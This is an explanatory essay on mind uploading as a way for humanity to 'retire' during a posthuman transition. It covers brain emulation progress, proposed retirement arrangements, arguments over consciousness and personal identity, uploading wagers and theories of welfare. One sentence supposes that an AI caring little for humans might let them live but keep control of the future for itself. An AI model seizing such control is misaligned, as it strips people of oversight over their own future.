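# A good retirement for uploaded human minds, and whether it can be secured

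## What an uploaded mind is, and what is meant by retiring humanity

Mind uploading is a proposed way of copying a human mind from a brain into a computer. It would involve scanning a person's brain in enough detail to rebuild its workings as a program. The program would remember, reason and (if the proposal is right) feel as that person did. Writers on the subject call the running mind an upload. Neuroscientists call the technique whole brain emulation, and the economist Robin Hanson shortens "emulation" to "em". Nobody has yet uploaded a human or even a fly.

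Uploading often comes up in discussions of what happens to people if they stop running the world. Some philosophers, roboticists and economists expect a posthuman transition, a period in which minds far more capable than present humans come to do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. These successors might be artificial or might descend from humans, and they might kill everybody else. A more hopeful possibility is that people alive at the time get to retire, which means living on in comfort without having to earn a living or run the world. An upload seems easy to support in retirement because it does not age or eat, and it can live in any surroundings that can be programmed.

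For such a retirement to be good for the person who was uploaded, the upload has to have experiences, be the same person, and have a life that goes well. Somebody also has to pay for the hardware and keep it safe, possibly for a very long time.

### What counts as an upload

An upload of a person must do more than imitate that person convincingly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less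 information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or find that there is none.

The definition doesn't specify how detailed the copy must be, and nobody knows how much detail is enough. Copying every neuron and connection may be sufficient, or the copy may also have to include individual molecules and their folded shapes, hormones, and the non-neuronal cells called glia. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment.

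An upload also has to be of someone in particular. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), the Carboncopies Foundation asks whether a claimed upload carries one individual's memories or synaptic weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons), and calls the model generic if it does not. By that standard, a perfect emulation of a typical human brain would be a major scientific achievement, but it would not provide a retirement for any particular person.

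Because an upload is a program, its operators can pause it, back it up, or change its running speed, meaning the number of subjective years it lives per calendar year. They can also start two copies from one scan, which philosophers call branching. These powers are much of the reason uploading is attractive as a way to retire, but they also create some of the danger.

### How one would make an upload

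The work begins while the brain is alive. To model a neuron, researchers need to know how it behaves as well as what it connects to, so they record its activity with implanted electrodes or with fluorescent indicators under a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on and off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and watch how the rest of the network responds. They use the recordings to help set the model's parameters and later to check the model.

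The next step is preservation. Technicians fix the brain chemically to hold its structure in place, then remove it from the skull. With every method now in use, this happens after death, and the scan that follows destroys the tissue. Someone whose brain is stored before the technology exists would therefore leave no detailed recordings of its activity. Anyone trying to upload that person would have to infer each neuron's behavior from its structure and chemistry alone, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

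Scanning usually means cutting the brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photographing each with an electron microscope. The images show individual synapses but little of the chemistry, such as which neurotransmitter a cell releases or which receptors the receiving cell has, and this chemistry affects how strongly one neuron drives another. Expansion microscopy partly solves this problem by swelling the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve a synapse, with molecular labels still in place.

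Reconstruction turns the pictures into a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which. Software aligns the sections and traces each neuron from one to the next, and people then correct its mistakes. This proofreading is slow and expensive, especially in mammals, whose neurons are large and have complicated shapes.

The modellers must then turn the diagram into a running simulation. The simplest common model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, treats the cell as a leaking bucket. Incoming signals fill it, charge drains away over time, and the cell fires and resets when the level reaches a threshold. Hodgkin–Huxley models follow the separate ion channels in the cell membrane and need far more data. Synapses may have fixed strengths or may change with use. A retiree with fixed synapses could presumably recall their old life but form few lasting memories of retirement.

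The last step is embodiment. The emulated brain needs input in a form it can process, including hormonal signals as well as light and sound, and something has to translate its output into speech and movement. The body could be a robot or a figure in a virtual world. Embodiment also lets researchers check the model further by comparing its behavior with the original animal's, though the value of this check became contentious in 2026.

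### How far the work had come by autumn 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective data rate of neural recording rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. Calcium imaging, an optical method, now covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and about a million cortical neurons in a mouse. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Mapping the connections between neurons has progressed faster. Several complete adult fruit fly connectomes exist, and the cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. The newest map covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

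Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse brain, with some 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion for humans to proofread. At that rate of $100 to $300 per neuron, proofreading a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion, so nobody will map one until software takes over the proofreading. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

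In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed 91 per cent behavioural accuracy and thought the fly conscious in a limited way, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). Eon had connected an existing connectome, simulated with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, to an existing model of a fly's body. The Carboncopies Foundation objected that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only triggered them. To make the same point, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team attached a worm's connectome to a virtual fly and trained the combination until it walked, as *The digital sphinx* describes. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author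 of the 2025 report, conceded to The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The male fly map set off another round of demonstrations in September, when hobbyists showed virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the source code he could find and reported that most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

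### Four things that retirement can mean

The idea of retiring humanity dates back at least to the 1990s, when Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that governments could tax robot industries to pay pensions, and lower the retirement age by stages until it reached birth. J. Storrs Hall used the word "retirement" for the whole transition in the Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* (2009), and credited the suggestion to Chris Peterson. In May 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom talked of humanity's "big retirement" in an interview with Steven Levy of WIRED. These writers agree that people would stop working because machines do the work better, but they do not all have the same arrangement in mind. At least four arrangements are under discussion.

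The most familiar is living on capital. Hall wrote his piece a week after a conference on human-level AI, where he had chaired a session on economics with Robin Hanson and the roboticist James Albus. He argued that once a computer can do a person's work, the cost of that work falls as fast as the cost of computing. A machine worker that costs a million dollars in one decade costs a thousand in the next and a dollar in the one after, with its price halving every year. Human wages can't fall that far, so people will have to live on what they own. "Everybody's going to need some capital," he wrote, and most people have little. Albus had worked out a detailed plan for moving from the present economy to one where everybody has some. Hall thought some such shift was necessary but did not insist on Albus's plan.

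A retiree who owns capital, such as shares or land, has a claim to the income from it whether or not she is useful to anyone. That claim is worth something only while somebody enforces it, and Hanson has argued that successors would maintain property law because they need it among themselves. Moravec's pension gives a slightly weaker claim. The pensioner has a right to payments but doesn't own what produces them, so whoever writes the tax law can reduce them.

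Daniel Faggella, founder of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, which studies how companies use AI, expects uploaded people to have no claim at all. In an interview with Koetsier, *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he says the most that people can hope for is to have their individual consciousnesses uploaded into something like a "sugar cube" of computing hardware. They would live through a trillion years of bliss while perhaps six hours passed outside. He gives no physical basis for these figures. The bliss would be like that of falling in love, eating ice cream, or Shakespeare writing his best sonnet, but multiplied a thousandfold in directions for which we have no words. It would last "until the great intelligence decides to do something actually productive with that compute". He calls this charity, and hopes for "a delightful bowing out".

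His reason is that human minds would have nothing to contribute. We do not let goldfinches or woodlice set policy on criminal law or sewer routes, and he thinks we are right not to, since a society run that way would hardly function. He expects to be in the goldfinch's position next to minds the size of planets that are a billion times quicker and more creative. In the rival picture, human minds merge with the greater intelligence and matter to it. He finds this "sparkling and lovely", but suspects that people believe it because they need to feel special in order to face what is coming. He does not rule out merging altogether. Brain–computer interfaces might help build the new minds, and he would like to take part in that "leveling up", but he sees few ways of staying relevant afterwards.

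Faggella is not gloomy about this, because he would count the rise of greater minds as the great moral good, provided they are the right ones. He calls such a mind a worthy successor and does not believe that racing ahead would automatically produce one. In *AGI That Saves Room for Us*, Faggella began his interview series on the subject with Bostrom.

Faggella's goldfinch comparison gives a good reason to deny the retirees a vote on how the successors run their affairs, but it does not show that the successors may, or will, take back the hardware when they find a better use for it. Small children can contribute nothing to sewer policy, yet the sewer department may not knock down their homes at will. In the United States, federal law protects even goldfinches. Whether successors would extend that sort of protection to us depends on their motives and institutions, so an argument about relative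 intelligence cannot settle it. Still, Faggella may well be right about the direction of risk, since a goldfinch's legal protection does not stop anyone from building on the field where it feeds.

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a post on an internet forum, proposes a third arrangement, in which people commit to keeping the Earth or the Solar System for humans only, indefinitely, before deciding what to do with the rest of the universe. This would set aside one star system out of something like a septillion. The main purpose is to help people think clearly about that decision. Some future full of digital or otherwise strange minds might be better than one full of people like us, but the post argues that people who expect to be replaced are in no state to judge, and compares their position to reasoning with a gun pointed at your head. If everyone now alive were guaranteed a place to live, they could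 consider the question more calmly.

The proposal assumes that the safety problem is solved and that humans make the choice. People would then be promising the sanctuary to themselves, and their retirement would begin with the largest decision in history. If their successors choose instead, the same protected planet is a gift from them. A reader's comment under the post rightly distinguishes a success in which humanity gets to live from a further one in which it also keeps control of the future. An AI that cared about us only a little might let us live but keep control of the future for itself.

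The post does not say whether someone who uploads after the sanctuary's wall goes up would keep her place inside. It lists digital humans among the "very weird" things that might fill the universe outside. But its appendix concludes that a future of virtual people might be thousands or millions of times better, if they could live equally good or better lives on fewer resources each.

In a solved world, nobody has to work because no practical aim needs human effort. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Deep Utopia* is about what people would do in such a world, told Coda Story that he expects us to reach that state or come close to it. Humans might keep a role as consumers of the abundance, which he compared to a Disneyland where every job is automated but children are still needed to enjoy it. In the WIRED interview, parts of which Futurism reported in *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction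 of Humanity Is a Risk*, he said he was asking what would be best for the people who now exist, including "the people in Bangladesh", so he means the solved world to be for everybody. The Disneyland comparison leaves open who would own the automated economy.

The answers to the same practical questions differ across the four arrangements. The writers state some of the answers below, and others follow from their proposals.

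| | Living on capital | Successors' charity | Reserved portion | Solved world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The retirees, out of what their property earns | The successors | Whoever would otherwise have used the planet or star system | The machines produce the goods; their owner is unspecified |
| Who can end it? | Anyone able to seize or tax away the property; also the retiree, by overspending | The successors, at any moment | Anyone outside strong enough to break the promise | Whoever controls the machines |
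| How long does it last? | As long as income covers costs and the titles hold | For Faggella, perhaps six hours of calendar time and a trillion subjective years | Indefinitely, by commitment | As long as the abundance goes on reaching people |
| Do retirees have a say? | As owners, and as voters if the state survives | No | At the start, if humans make the commitment; afterwards perhaps inside the wall | Unspecified |
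| Does it cover everyone? | Only people with capital, unless a scheme like Albus's spreads it | At the successors' discretion | Everyone alive when the promise is made; uploads uncertain | Yes, as Bostrom frames it |

The solved world column has the most gaps because a solved world describes how people live, while the other three columns describe what entitles them to live that way. Someone in a solved world still lives on her own property, on a grant of territory or on someone's goodwill. A shareholder and a guest could spend identical days there and notice no difference until the machines' controllers changed their minds. Much of the optimistic writing about abundance leaves out this distinction, perhaps because the police in today's rich countries protect both.

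The answers on duration are hard to compare because time can pass at a different rate for an upload than for the world outside. A biological retiree behind the sanctuary's wall needs decades of peace, and her descendants need millennia. A very fast upload could live a long life in the time its hosts take to review their hardware budget. If six hours of outside time really gives uploads a trillion years of experience, providing it asks little of a great intelligence, and Faggella's version looks much less bleak from inside the cube than from outside. If the uploads run at close to the speed of an ordinary brain, they experience only about six hours.

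Visitors to Bostrom's park must also be able to enjoy it. We would assume this of biological retirees, but for uploads it would need checking. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report, and none of the steps they describe, from chemically fixing the brain to giving its emulation a body, includes a test for either.

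## Whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be you

Without a test, the case for uploading as a retirement needs separate arguments that the upload would be conscious and that it would be you. A program that feels nothing can't enjoy a retirement, but an upload that does have experiences might still be somebody else, just as an identical twin would be conscious without being you.

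### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that an upload would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*. He admits that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but says the same is true of a mass of neurons, and he sees no difference in principle that would favour neurons.

Chalmers first supposes that engineers can build an electronic part for each neuron that gives exactly the same outputs for the same inputs, and can do the same for anything else in the brain that matters. This would be impossible if neurons did something no computer can calculate, so he assumes they don't. He then imagines tiny robots replacing your neurons with the new parts one at a time.

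1. Each new part affects its neighbours just as the old neuron did, so your behaviour never changes. If you said beforehand that you were conscious, you go on saying it.
2. Your consciousness either disappears at a single replacement, fades over many, or stays throughout.
3. Suppose it disappears at a single replacement. The robots could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces, and we can ask the same question about those. In the end, either consciousness fades over several pieces or one minute piece switches off a whole mind, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.
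4. Suppose it fades. Partway through, you might see only in black and white while you went on describing colours correctly and believing that nothing had changed. You would be conscious but badly wrong about your own experience, with no fault in how your mind was working.
5. The remaining possibility is that consciousness stays. At the end of the process you are a complete upload, so a complete upload can be conscious.

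Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. He thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer really is a computer. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, by contrast, because wetness depends on the material.

### Objections from physics and from biology

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, implies that the argument goes wrong at steps 3 and 4. The theory equates consciousness with phi, the degree to which a physical system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. Phi depends on the physical causes and effects among the components, whatever program they are running. Neurons act on one another in dense loops, whereas a transistor in an ordinary computer directly affects only a few others. Defenders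 of the theory therefore expect an ordinary computer to have very little phi, even when it is emulating a brain.

If integrated information theory is right, the choice of hardware matters a great deal to a retiree. Chalmers allows the replacement parts to be chips sitting where the neurons sat, or processes in a separate computer that communicates with the brain by radio. Chips with the brain's own pattern of physical connections might keep phi, the theory's measure of consciousness, high. An ordinary computer doing the same work would have almost none, so the upload would talk just as before but feel next to nothing. Chalmers finds this unbelievable, but Tononi's followers accept it. They also accept that some simple grids of logic gates, which do nothing interesting, would be highly conscious, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014. That is a good reason to doubt the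 theory, but not to rule it out.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not insist that life must be based on carbon. He collects several objections to the replacement argument, including the philosopher Ned Block's objection that it begs the question. If the material does matter, your experience would change during the replacement, but you might not notice, because experience can change without any feeling of change.

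Other critics deny that the new parts could ever do exactly what the old ones did. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use for signalling and that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it at an impractically large number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so their signalling helps keep them alive. If the new parts can't match all this, your behaviour may change too, and the argument fails at step 1.

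Seth also argues that the brain probably uses too little power to keep software separate from hardware, as ordinary computers do. That separation lets a program give the same result on any machine, but it requires constant error correction, which uses a lot of power. Whatever the brain computes may therefore be inseparable from the tissue that computes it, in which case a digital copy would perform a different computation that only approximates the original.

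These objections do not all apply equally to uploads. A chip in a living brain has to deal with real nitric oxide, but a complete emulation simulates the gas too. The difficulty is then how detailed the emulation must be and what resources that would take. Zanichelli and colleagues left the question of detail to experiment. Block's objection would apply even to a perfect emulation, but it shows only that Chalmers has not refuted the biological view, and gives us no reason to believe that view. Seth himself says that the practical objections do not rule out a conscious silicon system.

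The published replies to Seth mostly ask which property of life is supposed to matter for consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds it unclear which property computers lack or why it matters. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth was probably wrong to build it on predictive processing, the theory that brains work by constantly predicting their own inputs. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. But a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything, and we do not know whether consciousness is more like adding or digesting.

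The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), explains why trying uploading would not easily show whether it preserves consciousness. Suppose that surgeons replaced the part of your brain that multiplies numbers. You would still become aware of the answers, but you could not tell whether the implant had thought about them or had merely passed them to the rest of your mind. A long series of such replacements might be like having Alzheimer's disease together with a device that supplied every forgotten name, so that you never noticed the loss. Asking the finished uploads would not help either, since both sides expect them to say that they are conscious. Chalmers predicts that most people will be convinced once their friends and relatives have had partial replacements and behave normally. He is probably right, but their conviction would not be much evidence that they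 were correct.

Agar also wonders whether consciousness has a speed limit, because the fastest things our brains do, such as calculating where a ball will land, are unconscious. Such a limit would matter to anyone hoping to fit a long retirement into little calendar time. However, those processes are fast compared with the rest of the brain, and running every part of an upload a million times faster would leave the parts' relative speeds unchanged.

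### Three ways of uploading and three views of survival

Even if the upload is conscious, philosophers disagree about what would make it you. On the bodily view, you survive only as long as your brain or your living body does. On the psychological view, you survive if a later person's memories, plans and character descend from yours in the right way. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepted a form of the psychological view but argued that we should care about the psychological connections themselves rather than identity. Those connections could link you to two future people at once.

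The three views give different answers depending on how the upload is made.

| | Bodily view | Psychological view | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan that destroys the brain | You die and the upload is someone new | You survive as the upload | You keep what matters, whether or not we call the upload you |
| Scan that leaves the original alive | You are the one who gets up from the table | Disputed: you are the original, or neither of them | You are connected in the way that matters to both |
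| Neuron-by-neuron replacement | Disputed: you die at some point, die by degrees, or survive with new parts | You survive | You keep what matters throughout |

The destructive scan is the case that resembles present methods, and professional philosophers are divided about it. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Some 38 per cent called this survival and 31 per cent called it death. Of the 34 per cent who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of the 17 per cent who favoured a biological view. A repeat of the survey in 2020 added a question about uploading, which about 54 per cent called death and 27 per cent survival.

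Optimists have most trouble with the scan that leaves the original alive. Chalmers imagines that a man called Dave is uploaded without harm, which results in two people, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends, because BioDave is Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave would turn DigiDave into him. An optimist can say that you are whichever later person is your closest continuer, so DigiDave would be Dave once BioDave was dead, but then your survival would depend on what happened to somebody else.

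Branching can cause the same trouble with two computers and no surviving body. Ralph Stefan Weir's *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) compares copying your mind to one computer with copying it to two. The two uploads are not identical to each other, so you can't be both, and neither has the better claim to be you. Parfit's definition of identity excludes branching, so on that definition you survive one successful upload but not two. Parfit thought it absurd to dread the second copy, and took this as a sign that identity was never what mattered. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* retells a case Bernard Williams had used to make a related point about memory. A man named Charles claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes and gets every detail right, but his brother might wake up with the same memories, and they can't both be Fawkes.

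BioDave still goes home and grows old. DigiDave may have a thousand good years, and BioDave may be glad for him, but on the bodily view the man who signed up for the retirement gets none of them.

The optimists' best argument that a person could survive uploading relies on gradual replacement. Suppose that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with electronics each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single operation kills him, and if none does, the wholly electronic man at the end is Dave. If the operations are divided more finely, down to one neuron at a time, someone who disagrees must say either that losing one neuron can kill a person or that Dave dies by degrees. But brains replace their matter anyway, so if Dave dies by degrees, the same might be happening to all of us.

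Chalmers then speeds up the procedure. If Dave stays conscious throughout, he has one continuous stream of experience, and it should make no difference whether the work takes years or hours. It isn't obvious why minutes or seconds should be different either. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, as in the destructive scan, so perhaps Dave survives that too. This last step is the weakest, because ordinary things can survive gradual replacement of their parts but not sudden replacement of all of them. A ship that gets new planks over several years is still the same ship, while a ship built from scratch to the same design is a copy. Chalmers leans toward optimism about destructive uploading but says he would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident only about gradual replacement, whereas the existing methods all slice up dead brains.

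### Whether sending information can move a person

Eric Olson, a philosopher who thinks that human beings are biological organisms, questions the word "uploading". If an architect sends complete plans of a house to another city and builders put up a perfect copy, nobody would say that the house had moved. Olson thinks it equally odd to suppose that transferring information could move a human being to a computer. The New Atlantis reports that even Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher and transhumanist, has concluded that uploading won't work.

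Anyone who thinks that a person is a material object should find this objection persuasive. Someone who holds the psychological view can answer that a person is more like a novel, which survives the burning of its manuscript as long as there is a copy. But unlike a novel, Dave would care very much whether the surviving copy was him. The objection has less force against gradual replacement, which adds new parts to a working brain rather than sending a description elsewhere. Olson also considers whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it didn't move the person into the computer, which is close to Parfit's position.

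Weir argues that this position offers transhumanists less comfort than they suppose, because the view of identity that makes it possible to become posthuman also removes the usual reason for wanting to. Most people think survival is all or nothing, so that either you will wake up tomorrow or you won't. If they are right, there is good reason to want a thousand more years, but survival seems to depend on something like an indivisible soul, and we have no reason to expect a soul to be transferred with the data. If being the same person instead just consists in continuity of memory and character, uploading could preserve you in the only sense available. But identity would then be a much shallower matter, like whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before, and Parfit concluded that it does not deserve the enormous importance we give it.

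This is a real difficulty for anyone who finds death a tragedy and also thinks that a person is a pattern, but less of one for someone choosing between two futures. If continuity is all there is, your next biological year is no more deeply yours than an uploaded one, and any discount you apply for this must apply to both. Uploading may still come out worse, because Parfit thought our concern for our future selves should shrink as the psychological connections weaken. A person's connections to herself are usually strong over ten years but may be very weak over 900, so on Parfit's view the later centuries of a long retirement should count for less today.

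### Searle's wager

With neither question settled, a person who has to decide must bet. Agar argues that she should refuse. He calls the argument Searle's wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who holds that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them and so can never think. On the other side of the bet is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who expects uploads to be both conscious and vastly more intelligent than we are. The argument assumes that uploading destroys the brain, and its premises are roughly these:

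1. If Kurzweil is right, someone who uploads lives on with great new powers. If Searle is right, she dies and a machine with no inner life takes her place.
2. Someone who refuses lives on either way, with whatever enhancements her biological brain can take.
3. Informed and reasonable people disagree with Kurzweil, so nobody should treat the chance that Searle is right as negligible.
4. By the time uploading is possible, medicine will probably have extended biological life a great deal, so death will cost her a very long future.
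5. The extra benefits of uploading are not worth much more to her than the benefits she can have safely.

Agar concludes that uploading is irrational even for someone who thinks Kurzweil is probably right. His example is a person who gives Kurzweil an 80 per cent chance of being right, which is enough for her to defend the view vigorously in a seminar. He thinks a 20 per cent chance that Kurzweil is wrong, or even a smaller one, is enough reason for her to refuse. He supports the fifth premise by noting that most people would take a one-in-ten chance of $1 million over a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the expected winnings are equal, because a million dollars already buys most of what they want. Great enhancement might also make a parent stop caring about her children, which most parents would not consider an improvement.

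In *Searle's Wager* (2011), the philosopher Neil Levy replied to an earlier version of the argument, from Agar's book. That version seemed to rule out uploading if it carried any chance of death, a standard that would forbid almost everything. Levy's examples included crossing the road and the brain implants that Agar would allow, according to an account of the debate on the website of IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes.

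Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters, as the legal philosopher John Danaher recounts in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), but he still argued that the risk is large, because a careful thinker allows for being wrong when equally informed people disagree with her. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers you a bet in which you win a small sum if your philosophical convictions are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not take that bet. Danaher rightly objects that this only restates the wager. The example also makes refusing look easy by keeping the prize small, when the prize for uploading might be centuries of life.

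In a review of Agar's book, quoted in a forum post about *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Michael Hauskeller attacked the second premise. He argued that refusing to upload is not a safe bet, because biological people die too. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, Kenneth Hayworth describes the opposite mistake to the one Agar fears. He imagines our grandchildren asking why we let ourselves die when we could have had our brains preserved and later uploaded.

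The first premise also leaves out some outcomes. Agar considers only a conscious upload who is you and an upload with no consciousness, but the upload could be conscious and somebody else. That would be just as fatal to the person deciding, so the chance of death is higher than the argument about Searle alone implies. The upload could also be you and be miserable, for instance if someone made copies without your consent and mistreated them. Agar counts death as the worst result, but a life like that might be worse.

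### Thirty years against a thousand

Suppose a woman has 30 biological years left, and someone offers her a destructive upload with 1,000 subjective years to follow. She gives the upload an 80 per cent chance of being conscious, which is Agar's figure. She can't decide between the bodily and psychological views, so she gives it a 50 per cent chance of being her if it is conscious. Her chance of getting the thousand years is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so uploading gives her an expected 400 years, compared with 30 if she refuses. On this simple count, she should refuse only if her chance of getting the thousand years is below 3 per cent.

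Agar would say that a thousand years is not worth 33 times as much as thirty. If the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, a thousand years is worth just under six times as much as thirty, and she should refuse if her chance of success is below about 17 per cent. She should still accept at 40 per cent, so diminishing returns alone are not enough to make the wager work.

The option of living the 30 years first and uploading at the end does rescue it in many cases. If she can be sure of reaching the scanner in time, waiting is better than uploading at once, however optimistic she is, because it gives her the 30 years and the same chance of the thousand. But she might die suddenly, lose her memory to dementia, or find that the offer has lapsed. The table shows how likely she must be to miss the upload before uploading at once is better, assuming for simplicity that if she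 waits, she gets her 30 years in any case.

| Her beliefs | Chance of getting the thousand years | Go early if the risk of missing the upload is above | The same, if value grows with the square root of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful: 80% conscious, 90% her | 72% | 4% | 10% |
| Undecided: 80% conscious, 50% her | 40% | 7.5% | 33% |
| Doubtful: 50% conscious, 30% her | 15% | 20% | Never |

With present medicine, far more than one person in thirteen develops dementia before dying, so on the simple count the undecided woman has reason to be scanned early. If she values the later centuries less, she might wait until the first signs of decline. A scan that left her brain unharmed would remove most of the difficulty, because she could keep the recording and have someone start it only after her death. Chalmers says no such technology is on the horizon.

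If she has only three months left, uploading is worth trying even at odds of one in 4,000 on the simple count, or 1.6 per cent on the square-root version, provided that the uploaded life would be worth living. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill, so his argument against it for everyone else depends on his fourth premise, that life extension will probably come first. If biological medicine could also give her a thousand years, she would have no reason to gamble, and waiting might never become dangerous. But Danaher points out that the order in which we now expect the technologies to arrive is irrelevant to someone who faces the choice. If she is dying without the medicine, the upload may be her only chance.

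Schwitzgebel illustrates another advantage of waiting in a science fiction story. The first uploads might have neither an intact mind nor a world as rich as ours, though discussions of uploading usually assume both. The story's narrator can have a billion years of ecstatic dancing on a single dance floor, cut off from the world outside. He would keep some old memories without fully understanding them, and no new memory would last much more than an hour. He would also leave behind a teenage child, who wants him to go. A healthy person could turn this down and wait to see whether the technology improved, but someone with three months to live would have to decide whether a billion years on the dance floor was better than nothing.

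## What would make an uploaded life good for the person living it

Even if the upload is conscious and is you, a billion years of dancing might be a poor retirement. Philosophers call how well a life goes for the person living it "welfare", and distinguish it from how admirable the life is or how much good it does others. A nurse who works herself to exhaustion in an epidemic may live admirably but be miserable. A retirement should be good for the retiree, so welfare is the right measure, but philosophers disagree about what welfare is.

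### Three theories of welfare

According to hedonism, a person's welfare is the pleasure in her life minus the pain. Pleasure here means any experience that feels good, from a hot bath to finishing a proof. If h(t) is how good or bad she feels at moment t, with zero as neutral, her lifetime welfare is the area under h(t), counting area below zero as negative. For an upload, t has to be subjective time, not calendar time. Friends, money and everything else affect her welfare only by affecting how she feels.

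According to desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants for its own sake, with stronger desires counting for more. She doesn't have to feel anything when a desire is fulfilled. If she wants her daughter to be safe, the daughter's safety is good for her even if the two have lost touch. Many desire theorists count only the desires she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a variant on which she only has to believe that she is getting what she wants. Only states of mind matter on that variant, so it faces many of the same objections as hedonism.

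According to objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The usual lists include knowledge, achievement, friendship and pleasure, and some add autonomy.

The three theories disagree about how good life is for Joan, a retiree whose hosts keep her in a private simulation, permanently happier than almost anyone alive today. She believes that she conducts an orchestra in a city by the sea and that her husband adores her. There is no orchestra, and her husband is a simple program that feels nothing. She will never leave the simulation or want to.

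A hedonist has to say that Joan's life is going superbly. On this view, her hosts could improve it only by making her happier or running her longer. Discovering the truth about her husband would be bad for her because it would upset her, but the truth itself does her no harm.

For a desire theorist, whether Joan's life is good depends on what she wants. If she wants to be loved and to make music with other people, she is getting neither, however happy she feels. If she only ever wanted to feel loved, she has what she wanted. Her hosts could also rewrite her desires so that she wanted exactly the life she has. On the simplest form of the theory, her life would then go perfectly, which seems absurd. A desire theorist can avoid that result by counting only the desires Joan would keep if she knew how she got them, but then a good retirement depends partly on what she wanted before anyone altered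 her mind.

An objective-list theorist will give Joan's life a very high score for pleasure and almost nothing for knowledge, achievement or friendship, but it doesn't follow that her life is bad. Suppose that an ordinary life scores 1, that pleasure has a quarter of the total weight, and that Joan has ten times as much pleasure as an ordinary person. Pleasure alone then gives her a score of 2.5. To conclude that her life is bad, the theorist must either limit how much pleasure can contribute or require a good life to have some of everything on the list.

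### The experience machine

Joan's world is much like a machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). The machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you don't remember entering. Everybody else can use one too, so you don't need to stay out to look after them. In the 1974 version you come out every two years to choose your next experiences, and in the 1989 version you go in for life. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to go in.

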